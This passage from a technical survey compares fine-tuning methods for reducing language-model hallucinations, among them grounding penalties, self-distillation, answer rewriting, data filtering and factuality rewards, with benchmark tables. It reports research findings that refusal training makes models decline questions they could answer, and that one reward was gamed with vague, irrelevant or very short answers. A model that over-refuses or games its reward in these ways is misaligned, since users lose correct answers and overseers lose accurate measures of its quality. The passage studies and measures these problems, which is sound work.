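7. Repeat the search, at least with a few values, when the model or the mix of training data changes.

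Testing four weights with four runs each takes 16 rounds of fine-tuning, not counting the control with random labels. Many research groups can do this on a model with 4 billion parameters. For a much larger model, a developer may have to tune the weight on a smaller version and accept that the best weight for the larger model could be different.

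## What the penalty costs in fluency, skills and willingness to answer

Choosing the penalty's weight by experiment works only if the developer can tell when the penalty harms the model. The model may write worse prose, follow instructions less well, lose reasoning skill or knowledge, or withhold answers it could have got right, and any of these losses can happen without the others. Papers often claim that a method preserves "fluency" or "general capability", but these terms can cover any of the four.

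| Cost | Common measures | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Worse prose | Perplexity, word overlap with human text, human comparisons | Perplexity rises when a model is less certain, even if it writes the same text. Overlap marks down good paraphrases. People may judge content instead of style. |
| Weaker instruction-following | IFEval, AlpacaEval | IFEval covers only instructions that a program can check. AlpacaEval relies on a language model as judge. |
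| Weaker reasoning or knowledge | MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval | A correct letter, number or program says little about how well the model writes. |
| Over-abstention and less informative answers | Known questions declined, correct claims per answer | An error rate alone improves when the model says less. |

### Prose

Perplexity is a poor test of a grounding penalty because the penalty is meant to make the model less certain. Suppose a test answer has 100 tokens, ten of them in doubtful facts, and the penalty lowers the probability of those ten from 0.95 to 0.60. Perplexity rises by about 5 per cent, for example from 11.4 to 11.9. But a token with a probability of 0.60 is still the most probable option, so greedy decoding produces the same text. A developer can calculate perplexity separately for fact tokens and all other tokens, and treat a rise on the other tokens as a real warning.

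A model can also have good perplexity and still write terrible prose. In 2019, Li and colleagues tested penalties for repetition and copying on Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5, a collection of long answers to questions. The last column gives the share of short word sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same answer.

| Task and training | Perplexity | Word overlap (0–1) | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
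| ELI5, ordinary training | 21.0 | 0.130 | 61.7% |
| ELI5, penalty on repetition | 21.4 | 0.183 | 5.5% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, ordinary training | 8.3 | 0.368 | 1.4% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, penalty on repetition | 8.3 | 0.371 | 0.1% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, penalty on copying | 8.8 | 0.346 | 3.7% |

On ELI5, the penalty removed most of the repetition, but perplexity got slightly worse. In 150 comparisons, people preferred the penalised model's answers by a statistically significant margin. The evaluators considered both readability and accuracy, so their preference doesn't measure prose alone.

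In the last row, the penalty on copying reduced the share of word sequences taken from the prompt from 44.1 to 22.9 per cent, closer to the human rate of 16.0. But it also made the model repeat itself more often. Because suppressing one fault can make another more common, a test of prose should also check for faults that the penalty doesn't target.

The automatic measures also did not match human opinion in the tests of different penalty weights for overused words. At a weight of 100, people preferred the penalised model for a long conversation, although its perplexity and word overlap had both got worse.

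Changing how a model decodes text does not affect its perplexity. Li and colleagues also tried nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the most probable ones, on the ordinarily trained model. As they widened the set of eligible tokens, word overlap fell from 0.180 to 0.141, but perplexity stayed at 11.4 because the model had not changed. Perplexity therefore can't measure whether a decoding method like SEAL's makes text read worse.

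None of these penalties concerned facts. They show that an unlikelihood loss can preserve or improve prose quality when it targets a fault of style that a program can count exactly. The closest evidence for a factual penalty is Sun and colleagues' experiment with BART, in which human ratings of the replies rose slightly. The benchmarks in *PRISM* don't directly measure prose quality, so its results can't show whether the penalty makes a current model's writing vaguer, more awkward or more repetitive.

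### Instruction-following, reasoning and knowledge

*PRISM* does test general skills. The table gives the score with ordinary SFT, followed by the score with the penalty.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.19 → 76.93 | 78.21 → 77.54 | 50.70 → 47.72 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 85.14 → 86.20 | 88.02 → 85.67 | 51.86 → 53.30 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.27 → 81.71 | 83.54 → 85.98 | 40.85 → 47.80 |
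| IFEval (instructions) | 60.81 → 63.40 | 45.66 → 61.92 | 45.84 → 43.07 |
| **Average** | 75.35 → 77.06 | 73.86 → 77.78 | 47.31 → 47.97 |

The average rises on all three models, but on two of them a single test accounts for the whole gain. Qwen3-8B gained 16.26 points on IFEval but lost 2.35 on GSM8K and 0.67 on MMLU. Its IFEval score with ordinary SFT, 45.66, is unusually low. The smaller Qwen model scored 60.81 with the same training, and SEAL and NOVA (a method that filters out unfamiliar training answers) both scored 61.00 on the same 8B model. If ordinary SFT had also reached 60.81 on the 8B model, the average would have risen by about 0.1 points instead of 3.9.

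Llama's HumanEval score rose by 6.95 points, while its MMLU and IFEval scores each fell by almost three. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the rise represents about 11 more solved. Without HumanEval, Llama's average would have fallen by 1.4 points. Only Qwen3-4B improved on every test.

The penalised models did better in eight of 12 comparisons. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, they would do at least that well about 19 per cent of the time. These single runs rule out a collapse in general skills, but not a loss of two or three points in one of them. Llama's lower MMLU score is worth re-testing, because SEAL also scored about two points below ordinary SFT when Llama was tested on MMLU.

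The component test on Qwen3-4B suggests that the penalty does more harm when it isn't limited to fact tokens. Without the mask that sets this limit, the general average fell to 72.97, below ordinary SFT. Most of the drop again came from IFEval, which also fell sharply in the run with the smallest penalty weight, so the drop may partly be noise. MMLU fell too, from 76.19 with ordinary SFT to 74.68.

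Huang and colleagues tested whether SEAL, their method with the [REJ] token, harms instruction-following. They fine-tuned three models on Deita, a selection of high-quality instruction data, then evaluated them on IFEval and on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better.

| Model | AlpacaEval, SFT → SEAL | IFEval, SFT → SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.43 → 70.47 | 53.84 → 54.08 |
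| Mistral 7B | 61.34 → 61.70 | 53.48 → 53.96 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 76.56 → 77.24 | 57.79 → 58.03 |

All six scores rose slightly. The differences are tiny, since 0.24 points on IFEval is two of its 834 instructions, but there is no sign of harm. Of these benchmarks, AlpacaEval comes closest to testing prose, because the judge reads whole answers. However, Huang and colleagues trained the models they tested for factual accuracy on Wikipedia questions instead of Deita, so no single model in their experiments shows both the factual gain and the preserved instruction-following.

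### Less informative answers

A model can raise the share of its claims that are correct by making fewer claims. For biographies, Huang and colleagues report the average number of correct claims as well as the FActScore. Dividing the number of correct claims by the FActScore gives the approximate total, and subtracting the correct claims from that total gives the number of unsupported claims in the last column. The estimate is rough because FActScore is an average over answers.

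| Model | Version | Correct claims | FActScore | Unsupported claims (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before fine-tuning | 29.3 | 33.1% | 59 |
| | SFT | 13.9 | 25.0% | 42 |
| | SEAL | 17.7 | 29.8% | 42 |
| Mistral 7B | Before fine-tuning | 21.3 | 29.9% | 50 |
| | SFT | 9.9 | 18.1% | 45 |
| | SEAL | 13.5 | 21.7% | 49 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Before fine-tuning | 28.9 | 32.3% | 61 |
| | SFT | 15.9 | 28.1% | 41 |
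| | SEAL | 18.4 | 29.2% | 45 |

SEAL's biographies contained more correct claims than those from ordinary SFT on all three models, so its higher FActScore did not come from shorter or vaguer answers. They also seem to have contained at least as many unsupported claims, which means that a larger share of the claims was correct but readers would have seen no fewer errors. Fine-tuning itself had a larger effect, roughly halving the number of correct claims, perhaps because the training answers were short introductions to Wikipedia articles.

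LongFact, another test of long answers, gives credit for up to 48 supported facts. On Llama 3 8B, SEAL raised the share of supported facts from 68.8 to 72.8 per cent, while the score for the number of supported facts barely changed, from 63.3 to 63.1. On the two Mistral models, both measures rose.

*PRISM* does not report a count of claims. Its PopQA and TriviaQA scores count correct answers, so widespread refusals would have lowered them, but five of the six scores rose. This is reasonable evidence against over-abstention on short questions with supporting passages, but it doesn't cover long answers, where a model could avoid risk by replacing "born in Graz in 1902" with "born in Austria".

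### Why refusal training spreads to known questions

Over-abstention is best documented in models that learned to say "I don't know". A grounding penalty doesn't teach that reply, so results from those models are not estimates of the penalty's effect. They do show how training on doubtful questions can affect answers to safe ones.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, analysed the problem through gradients. For a small training step on example a, the drop in the loss on another example b is approximately

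influence = η × ⟨gradient of the loss on a, gradient of the loss on b⟩

where η is the step size. Suppose a is an unknown question with the target "I don't know". Its influence on other unknown questions with that target is useful, because it makes the model more likely to decline them. Its influence on known questions with the same target is the cause of over-abstention. Zhu and colleagues subtract the harmful average from the useful one to get a score S, and multiply the loss on each refusal example by

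weight = exp(S/T) / average of exp(S/T) over the refusal examples

The temperature T controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose two training questions both have an influence of 0.8 on unknown questions, but influences of 0.2 and 0.6 on known ones. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.2, and at T = 0.5 their weights are 1.38 and 0.62, so the model learns to decline mainly from the question that does less harm to known ones. Zhu and colleagues report that their method performs better overall than earlier refusal-training methods. A developer could calculate the same influence for a grounding penalty, to find doubtful facts whose penalties also lower confidence in well-known ones.

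### When errors halve and correct answers fall

Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After training, a cautious version answers 45 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 35. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, sort such results by what the model could do before training:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
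|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions the model got right before | N₁ = 45 | N₂ = 0 | N₃ = 15 |
| 40 questions the model got wrong before | – | N₄ = 20 | N₅ = 20 |

They calculate one score for answering and another for abstaining, then take the harmonic mean of the two as a reliability score:

answering F1 = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

abstaining F1 = 2N₅ / (N₃ + N₄ + 2N₅)

The next table adds a selective version that also declines 20 of the unknown questions, but none of the known ones.

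| Measure | Before | Cautious | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, of all questions | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Right, of questions answered | 60% | 69% | 75% |
| Unknown questions declined | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Right, of all questions | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Known questions declined | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Answering F1 | – | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Reliability score | – | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The cautious version lost a quarter of its correct answers, as the fourth and fifth rows show. A paper that reported only the first three rows could present this version as a clear success. The F1 scores rank the two versions correctly but don't show the size of the loss.

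The cautious version avoids 20 wrong answers but gives up 15 correct ones, or 0.75 correct answers per error avoided. Under the scoring rule described earlier, that trade is worthwhile if an error loses more than 0.75 points. The selective version gives up no correct answers.

Some combined scores can reward a model for guessing wrongly instead of declining. An and Xu criticise an older reliability score that multiplies the share of questions answered by the share not answered wrongly, then adds the share declined times the share answered correctly. If every question is beyond the model's knowledge, a model that always declines scores 0, while one that answers half the questions wrongly and declines the rest scores 0.25.

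### How many correct answers refusal training loses

An and Xu used R-Tuning to train two models to decline questions, with training questions from Pararel, a set of simple factual relations. They tested the models on more Pararel questions and on three other sets. The table gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly, averaged over three runs. The middle row for each model shows the effect of inviting "I don't know" in the prompt, without any training.

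| Model | Version | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary prompt | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| | Prompt inviting refusal | 31.7 | 55.3 | 18.1 | 56.4 |
| | R-Tuning | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary prompt | 44.1 | 51.7 | 27.6 | 68.8 |
| | Prompt inviting refusal | 27.4 | 44.9 | 19.4 | 60.5 |
| | R-Tuning | 31.8 | 15.1 | 4.5 | 19.9 |

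R-Tuning lowered Llama's score by 8.3 points on Pararel, where the questions resemble the training data. It lowered the score by 42.1 points on TriviaQA, and on SciQ the model lost more than three-quarters of its correct answers. Testing only on questions like the training data would therefore have missed most of the loss. R-Tuning used the prompt that invites refusal, which alone accounts for 13.1 of the 42.1 points on TriviaQA. The other 29.0 came with the fine-tuning.

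The drop in performance depends heavily on the training questions. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used R-Tuning to train the same Llama model on TriviaQA. The model's answering F1 on SciQ was 69.9 out of 100, compared with 32.1 after training on Pararel. The two experiments judged answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

An and colleagues trace part of the problem to wrong labels near the boundary of a model's knowledge. A lucky guess can get an unknown question labelled as known, and a badly formatted answer can get a known question labelled as unknown. They trained a probe like the one Zhang and colleagues used as a filter, and its predictions were barely better than chance for the questions closest to its dividing line. Their method, GeoDe, therefore keeps only the quarter of questions farthest from the line. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA,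 training on these gave a reliability score of 77.6 out of 100, compared with 73.2 for the quarter closest to the line.

Cleaner labels did not remove the trade-off. In one experiment, An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that had real answers as targets. As that share rose, the models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. An and colleagues describe over-abstention as an open challenge.

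In their tests with supporting passages, the model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Every passage contained the answer, though the model sometimes failed to find it. The table shows some of the results. Probe-Tuning, an earlier method, uses a probe to choose which training questions to relabel, without removing any.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Correct answers lost per error avoided | Reliability score |
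|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | – | – |
| Prompt inviting refusal | 58.1% | 17.9% | 24.0% | 1.20 | 57.0 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% | 0.60 | 63.7 |
| Probe-Tuning, probe reads the question | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 0.25 | 61.0 |
| GeoDe, probe reads question and answer | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% | 0.79 | 69.3 |

R-Tuning cut wrong answers by more than half but lost about ten correct answers per hundred questions. GeoDe has the best reliability score and the fewest errors, but also the fewest correct answers in the table. Probe-Tuning has a lower reliability score than R-Tuning, but it kept almost all the correct answers and more than halved the errors. GeoDe beats Probe-Tuning only if the scoring rule deducts more than about three points per error. A paper should therefore report how many questions the model got right, got wrong and declined, so that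 readers can apply their own deduction for errors.

### A sufficient test of "no harm to fluency"

To claim that a grounding penalty leaves prose intact, a developer needs people to compare answers from the penalised model and an ordinary SFT model. The judges should not know which model wrote which answer, and should say which reads better regardless of whether the facts are right. The prompts should call for long factual answers, where the penalty acts most directly, and for writing such as letters and stories, where it should have no effect. Before the test, the developer should state how large a loss would count as harm. Finding no significant difference in 150 comparisons would be weak evidence that the prose is unharmed, because the 95 per cent margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and it takes about 400 comparisons to reduce that to five.

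Human checks can be supported by useful automatic ones, such as perplexity on tokens that don't state facts, repetition rate and answer length. A vague answer can still read well, so the test also needs to count the correct and incorrect claims in each long answer. For short questions, it needs to measure the share of questions the model could answer before the penalty but now declines or gets wrong, including questions unlike the training data.

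The same evaluation should include the skill benchmarks and use the repeated training runs already recommended for choosing the weight. Every test should use the same trained models and the same decoding method. Otherwise, the factual gain may come from one model and the evidence that nothing was lost from another.

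## Whether other changes to fine-tuning work as well

A grounding penalty needs labels showing which statements lack support, and the developer must tune its weight and check for side effects. Other changes to fine-tuning avoid some of this work. A developer can keep the model's predictions close to its earlier ones, change the training answers, give the model evidence during training, or train it on a score for the whole answer instead of having it imitate example answers.

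### Staying close to earlier predictions

Kaplan and colleagues' remedy for lost knowledge is self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, reads each training example alongside the model in training, called the student. The loss grows as their predictions diverge:

total loss = SFT loss + λ × τ² × average over tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The temperature τ divides every logit before the softmax, so a value below 1 exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues first trained for one pass on known facts alone, to teach the model the question format, and froze the result as the teacher. They then continued training on the mixture of known and unknown facts with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

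In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary SFT. The model still learned 93.4 per cent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 per cent under ordinary SFT.

The formula helps explain how both are possible. In the first worked example, the model gave Graz a probability of 0.05 and Vienna 0.60. If that model is the teacher and both λ and τ are 1, the loss is lowest when each of the student's probabilities is halfway between the training target and the teacher's prediction, which gives 0.525 for Graz and 0.30 for Vienna. (At τ = 0.5, Graz settles at about 0.61.) If the teacher had already given Graz 0.95, the halfway point would be 0.975. Self-distillation therefore limits confidence most in claims to which the teacher gave low probability, much as a penalty based on the model's prior knowledge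 would. It distributes the remaining probability according to the teacher's predictions. This calculation follows from the loss but does not appear in the paper. Graz is still the most probable answer, so greedy decoding outputs it whether it is true or false.

The benefit depends on preserving the model's predictions. Kaplan and colleagues tried four methods that instead restrict changes to the parameters, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The best ended at 83.4 per cent on held-out facts, compared with 90.8 for self-distillation and 78.0 for ordinary SFT. In a separate experiment with 10,000 invented places, they applied the distillation loss only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. The model lost about 3 points, compared with about 10 when they chose 76 tokens at random.

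On the public Alpaca instruction data, they compared self-distillation with ordinary SFT and with training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

| Training on Alpaca | AlpacaEval | Held-out facts at the end | Change from the highest score in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 |
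| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 |

Self-distillation's lead on AlpacaEval may be noise. The test used 200 instructions, and three evaluations of the same starting model gave scores from 37.8 to 39.8 per cent. Self-distillation's lead on held-out facts is about 13 of 229 questions.

Training only the attention layers works by preventing the model from learning new facts. In the controlled experiment, the model learned 1 per cent of the unknown facts and kept 93.1 per cent of the held-out ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts, gave almost the same result as ordinary SFT. The paper is inconsistent about training the whole attention block. It calls this insufficient in one passage, but the accompanying results show the highest held-out score of any restricted version.

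Neither method needs a fact-checker or evidence labels, although self-distillation requires running the teacher on every example. Both protect the model's prior knowledge, but the experiments don't show whether either reduces invented answers about facts the model never learned.

### Rewriting answers to fit the model's knowledge

If training on unfamiliar claims teaches a model to answer when it lacks the relevant information, a developer can remove those claims from the training data. An early method, FLAME (2024), replaced human answers to factual questions with the base model's own answers, on the assumption that these would mostly draw on information the model had already learned. But a base model also generates false claims, which then become part of FLAME's training data.

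Becker and colleagues compared FLAME with three other ways of limiting training answers to what the model knows. They trained Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 crowd-written examples, changing only the answers.

- **UNITcut** deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's own answers, as FLAME does, but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.
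- **Recall Rewrite** starts from the human answer and tests the base model on each claim with five questions, sampling two answers to each. It keeps the claim if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one.

In both rewriting methods, an OpenAI model writes a new answer from the remaining claims, or a refusal if too little remains. Recall Rewrite kept 79.4 per cent of the claims that depended on the model's knowledge.

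The trained models then wrote biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects from WildHalu, a test set that includes many things without a Wikipedia page. The number of unsupported claims is again estimated from the number of supported claims and their share of all claims.

| Training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims in biographies | Unsupported claims (estimated) | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
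|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

FLAME did no better than the original answers. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but it declined half the biographies and made about half as many supported claims. Its FActScore on biographies was 76.4, against 34.1 for ordinary SFT, but this version of the score counts every refusal as fully supported. Without refusals, the averages would be about 52 and 34, so refusals account for more than half of the gain. Becker and colleagues describe the result as a more conservative response policy, though they found that the model almost always declined to write about people about whom the ordinary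 model had made false claims.

UNITcut offers better evidence that changing the data can improve the answers themselves. Its model made almost as many supported claims as the ordinary model and about a third fewer unsupported ones, and it refused no more often. This is a little surprising, since Qin and colleagues found that token probabilities could not separate true claims from false ones. But UNITcut only has to estimate which training claims are unfamiliar, and it can improve the data even if it misjudges many of them.

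Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern with another model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised its share of supported claims from 37.3 to 47.3 per cent on biographies and from 77.9 to 82.7 per cent on WildHalu.

Recall Rewrite did slightly worse than ordinary SFT on general skills, averaging 0.9 points lower over four tests. It lost 3.2 points on IFEval because it declined 30 of the 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing. On a set of questions in which half refer to things that do not exist, it declined 79.1 per cent of that half, up from 50.7, but it also declined more of the answerable questions.

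Recall Rewrite and UNITcut check claims against only the model's prior knowledge, while Evidence Rewrite also uses Wikipedia. Recall Rewrite needs the most compute because it samples ten answers for every claim. Becker and colleagues say its testing would have to use less compute before developers could apply it to large training sets.

### Filtering whole examples

NOVA, the method that Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, propose, drops whole examples instead of rewriting them. It samples several answers to each training prompt and uses a classifier to group those with the same meaning. It then finds the group that best matches the training answer. If six of ten samples say Vienna, three say Graz and one says Linz, a training answer of Graz matches 0.3 of them. The familiarity score is

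familiarity = share of samples in the matching group / spread of the samples

where the spread measures how much the model's internal representations of the sampled answers differ. A familiar example is therefore one for which the model answers consistently and agrees with the training answer. Selecting by familiarity alone made the model worse at following instructions, so NOVA also ranks the examples by quality, averages the two ranks and keeps the top few per cent.

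On Alpaca, training on the best 5 per cent of the 52,002 examples raised the FActScore on biographies from 42.4 to 50.3. The number of correct facts did not fall, and the model answered every prompt. Three other methods that select for quality but do not filter out unfamiliar knowledge scored between 47.9 and 48.2 with the same amount of data, so most of the 7.9-point gain did not require that filter. The best amount of data also depended on the task. When Si and colleagues kept 15 per cent instead of 5, the biography score fell to 45.9, but average accuracy on questions with supplied passages rose from 44.8 to 48.4.

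*PRISM* includes NOVA in its main comparison, which makes it the most direct test of filtering against a grounding penalty.

| Model | Factual average: SFT | Factual average: NOVA | Factual average: *PRISM* | General average: SFT | General average: NOVA | General average: *PRISM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.01 | 74.35 | 74.49 | 75.35 | 74.11 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.98 | 74.89 | 75.73 | 73.86 | 77.78 | 77.78 |
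| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.47 | 67.15 | 72.91 | 47.31 | 49.14 | 47.97 |

The penalty has a higher factual average than NOVA on all three models, but the 0.14-point gap on Qwen3-4B is far too small to be meaningful. The gap on Llama is large mainly because NOVA scored below ordinary SFT, by 7.3 points on PopQA and 4.0 on HHEM. NOVA had the better general average on Llama.

The comparison may also understate what NOVA can do, because Xu and colleagues replaced its quality model with an off-the-shelf one and, as in their re-test of SEAL, supplied passages with the short questions.

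### Training with the evidence in view

Instead of removing an unsupported answer, a developer can add the missing support. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) places a relevant passage directly before each target response and computes the loss on the response alone:

loss = −Σ log p(response token | request, passage, earlier response tokens)

In effect, this adds the missing biography to the second case in the first worked example.

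The researchers trained models on about 29,000 instruction examples with passages. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same responses without the passages. Both versions received passages with the test questions. The table gives average accuracy on 11 sets of questions, then accuracy on one set in which the passage contradicts what the model has learned.

| Model | All 11 sets, ordinary training | All 11 sets, trained with passages | Conflicting passages, ordinary training | Conflicting passages, trained with passages |
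|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Accuracy improved in 28 of the 33 combinations of model and question set, and the average over eight general benchmarks hardly changed (68.4 against 68.2). Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, since only one version had seen passages in training. When the researchers computed the loss on the passages as well, the model relied on them less and remembered more.

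The method helps a model base its answers on text in the prompt, but it can weaken the model when that text is missing. Without passages, models trained this way scored about the same as ordinary models or worse. The paper suggests switching between two versions of the model, depending on whether a document is available.

Evidence in the prompt may not make unfamiliar facts harmless either. When the researchers trained on invented facts with supporting passages, the average over the 11 sets was 49.1, compared with 59.2 for the original data. The two data sets may differ in other ways, but the result fits the interference account, in which even a well-supported new fact can disturb old ones.

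### Scoring whole answers

SFT and most of these alternatives train on answers that someone prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, and each answer is made more or less likely according to a score, so training can address the errors the model currently makes.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use the simplest possible score. A program retrieves passages from web pages collected for each prompt, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if the passages contradict anything in the answer and 1 otherwise. Training maximises

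average of [reward − β × KL(model ‖ starting model)]

where the second term keeps the model close to its starting point. An invented detail that the passages do not mention still earns the full reward, so this method penalises refuted claims rather than all claims without support. An honest "I don't know" also earns 1.

They compared this reward with several alternatives on two Qwen3 models. The SFT version trained on the most factual of eight answers the model wrote itself, and the DPO version on pairs of more and less factual answers. Another reinforcement-learning version used the share of supported claims as its reward. The table gives the share of wrong claims in long answers and the share of short questions answered wrongly.

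| Training | Qwen3-8B, long | Qwen3-8B, short | Qwen3-4B, long | Qwen3-4B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| SFT on own best answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| Share of supported claims as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

These reductions are much larger than the differences between SFT and DPO, and most of them came with little loss of correct answers. On biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, where the prompt invited refusals, the reported rates imply that wrong answers fell from about 71 to 27 per cent of questions and right ones from about 20 to 18. The model lost roughly 0.05 correct answers for each error avoided, far fewer than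 with the refusal training in the previous section. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lost about 0.2.

Rewarding the share of supported claims harmed the writing more than the all-or-nothing reward did. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, because the model learned to increase its reward by making true statements that were vague or irrelevant. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score was 53.9. But when β was too small (0.001), one version trained with that reward began to write very short answers that contained nothing to contradict. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

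The average over ten general tests changed by less than a point on both models. However, Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever any general benchmark fell by more than 10 per cent, which makes the small change weaker evidence. We also can't infer much about a grounding penalty from the SFT result, because that version had no term to lower the probability of false claims.

The method needs web pages for every prompt and a large checking model that runs throughout training. It suits tasks where an outside source should support the answer. The behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning of Wu, Liu and colleagues instead needs known correct answers, so it suits subjects such as mathematics. Its results in those subjects cannot be compared with error rates in biographies.

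### Where a penalty has an advantage

A grounding penalty fits into a single, ordinary fine-tuning run, with no teacher model and no new answers from the model during training. If the reference is a document or an outside source, the labels do not depend on the model, so a developer can prepare them once and reuse them. *PRISM* trained all three of its models on the same labelled data. A developer has to recompute familiarity scores and rerun Recall Rewrite for each base model, because each has learned different facts.

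A penalty can also act on a single span, whereas NOVA discards a good answer along with its one doubtful date, and the all-or-nothing reward treats an answer with one error the same as one with ten. UNITcut, Recall Rewrite and loss masking share this advantage because they also work on separate claims.

The difference matters most for false claims to which the model already gives a high probability. Suppose it gives a false birthplace a probability of 0.95 before fine-tuning, and the training answer repeats the error. Recall Rewrite would treat the claim as known and keep it. Masking would leave its probability unchanged, and self-distillation would raise it to about 0.975. An unlikelihood penalty with a relative weight of 0.25 would push it towards 0.80, provided that an outside check had flagged the claim. Reinforcement learning could push it lower still, but would take much more compute.

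A developer could combine a penalty with self-distillation to discourage flagged claims while protecting older knowledge, but the two terms would partly offset each other. With λ and τ both set to 1 for the distillation term, the probability of the same false birthplace would settle at (1 + 0.95)/(2 + 0.25), or about 0.87, instead of 0.80. The penalty would therefore need a higher weight than in a run without a teacher.
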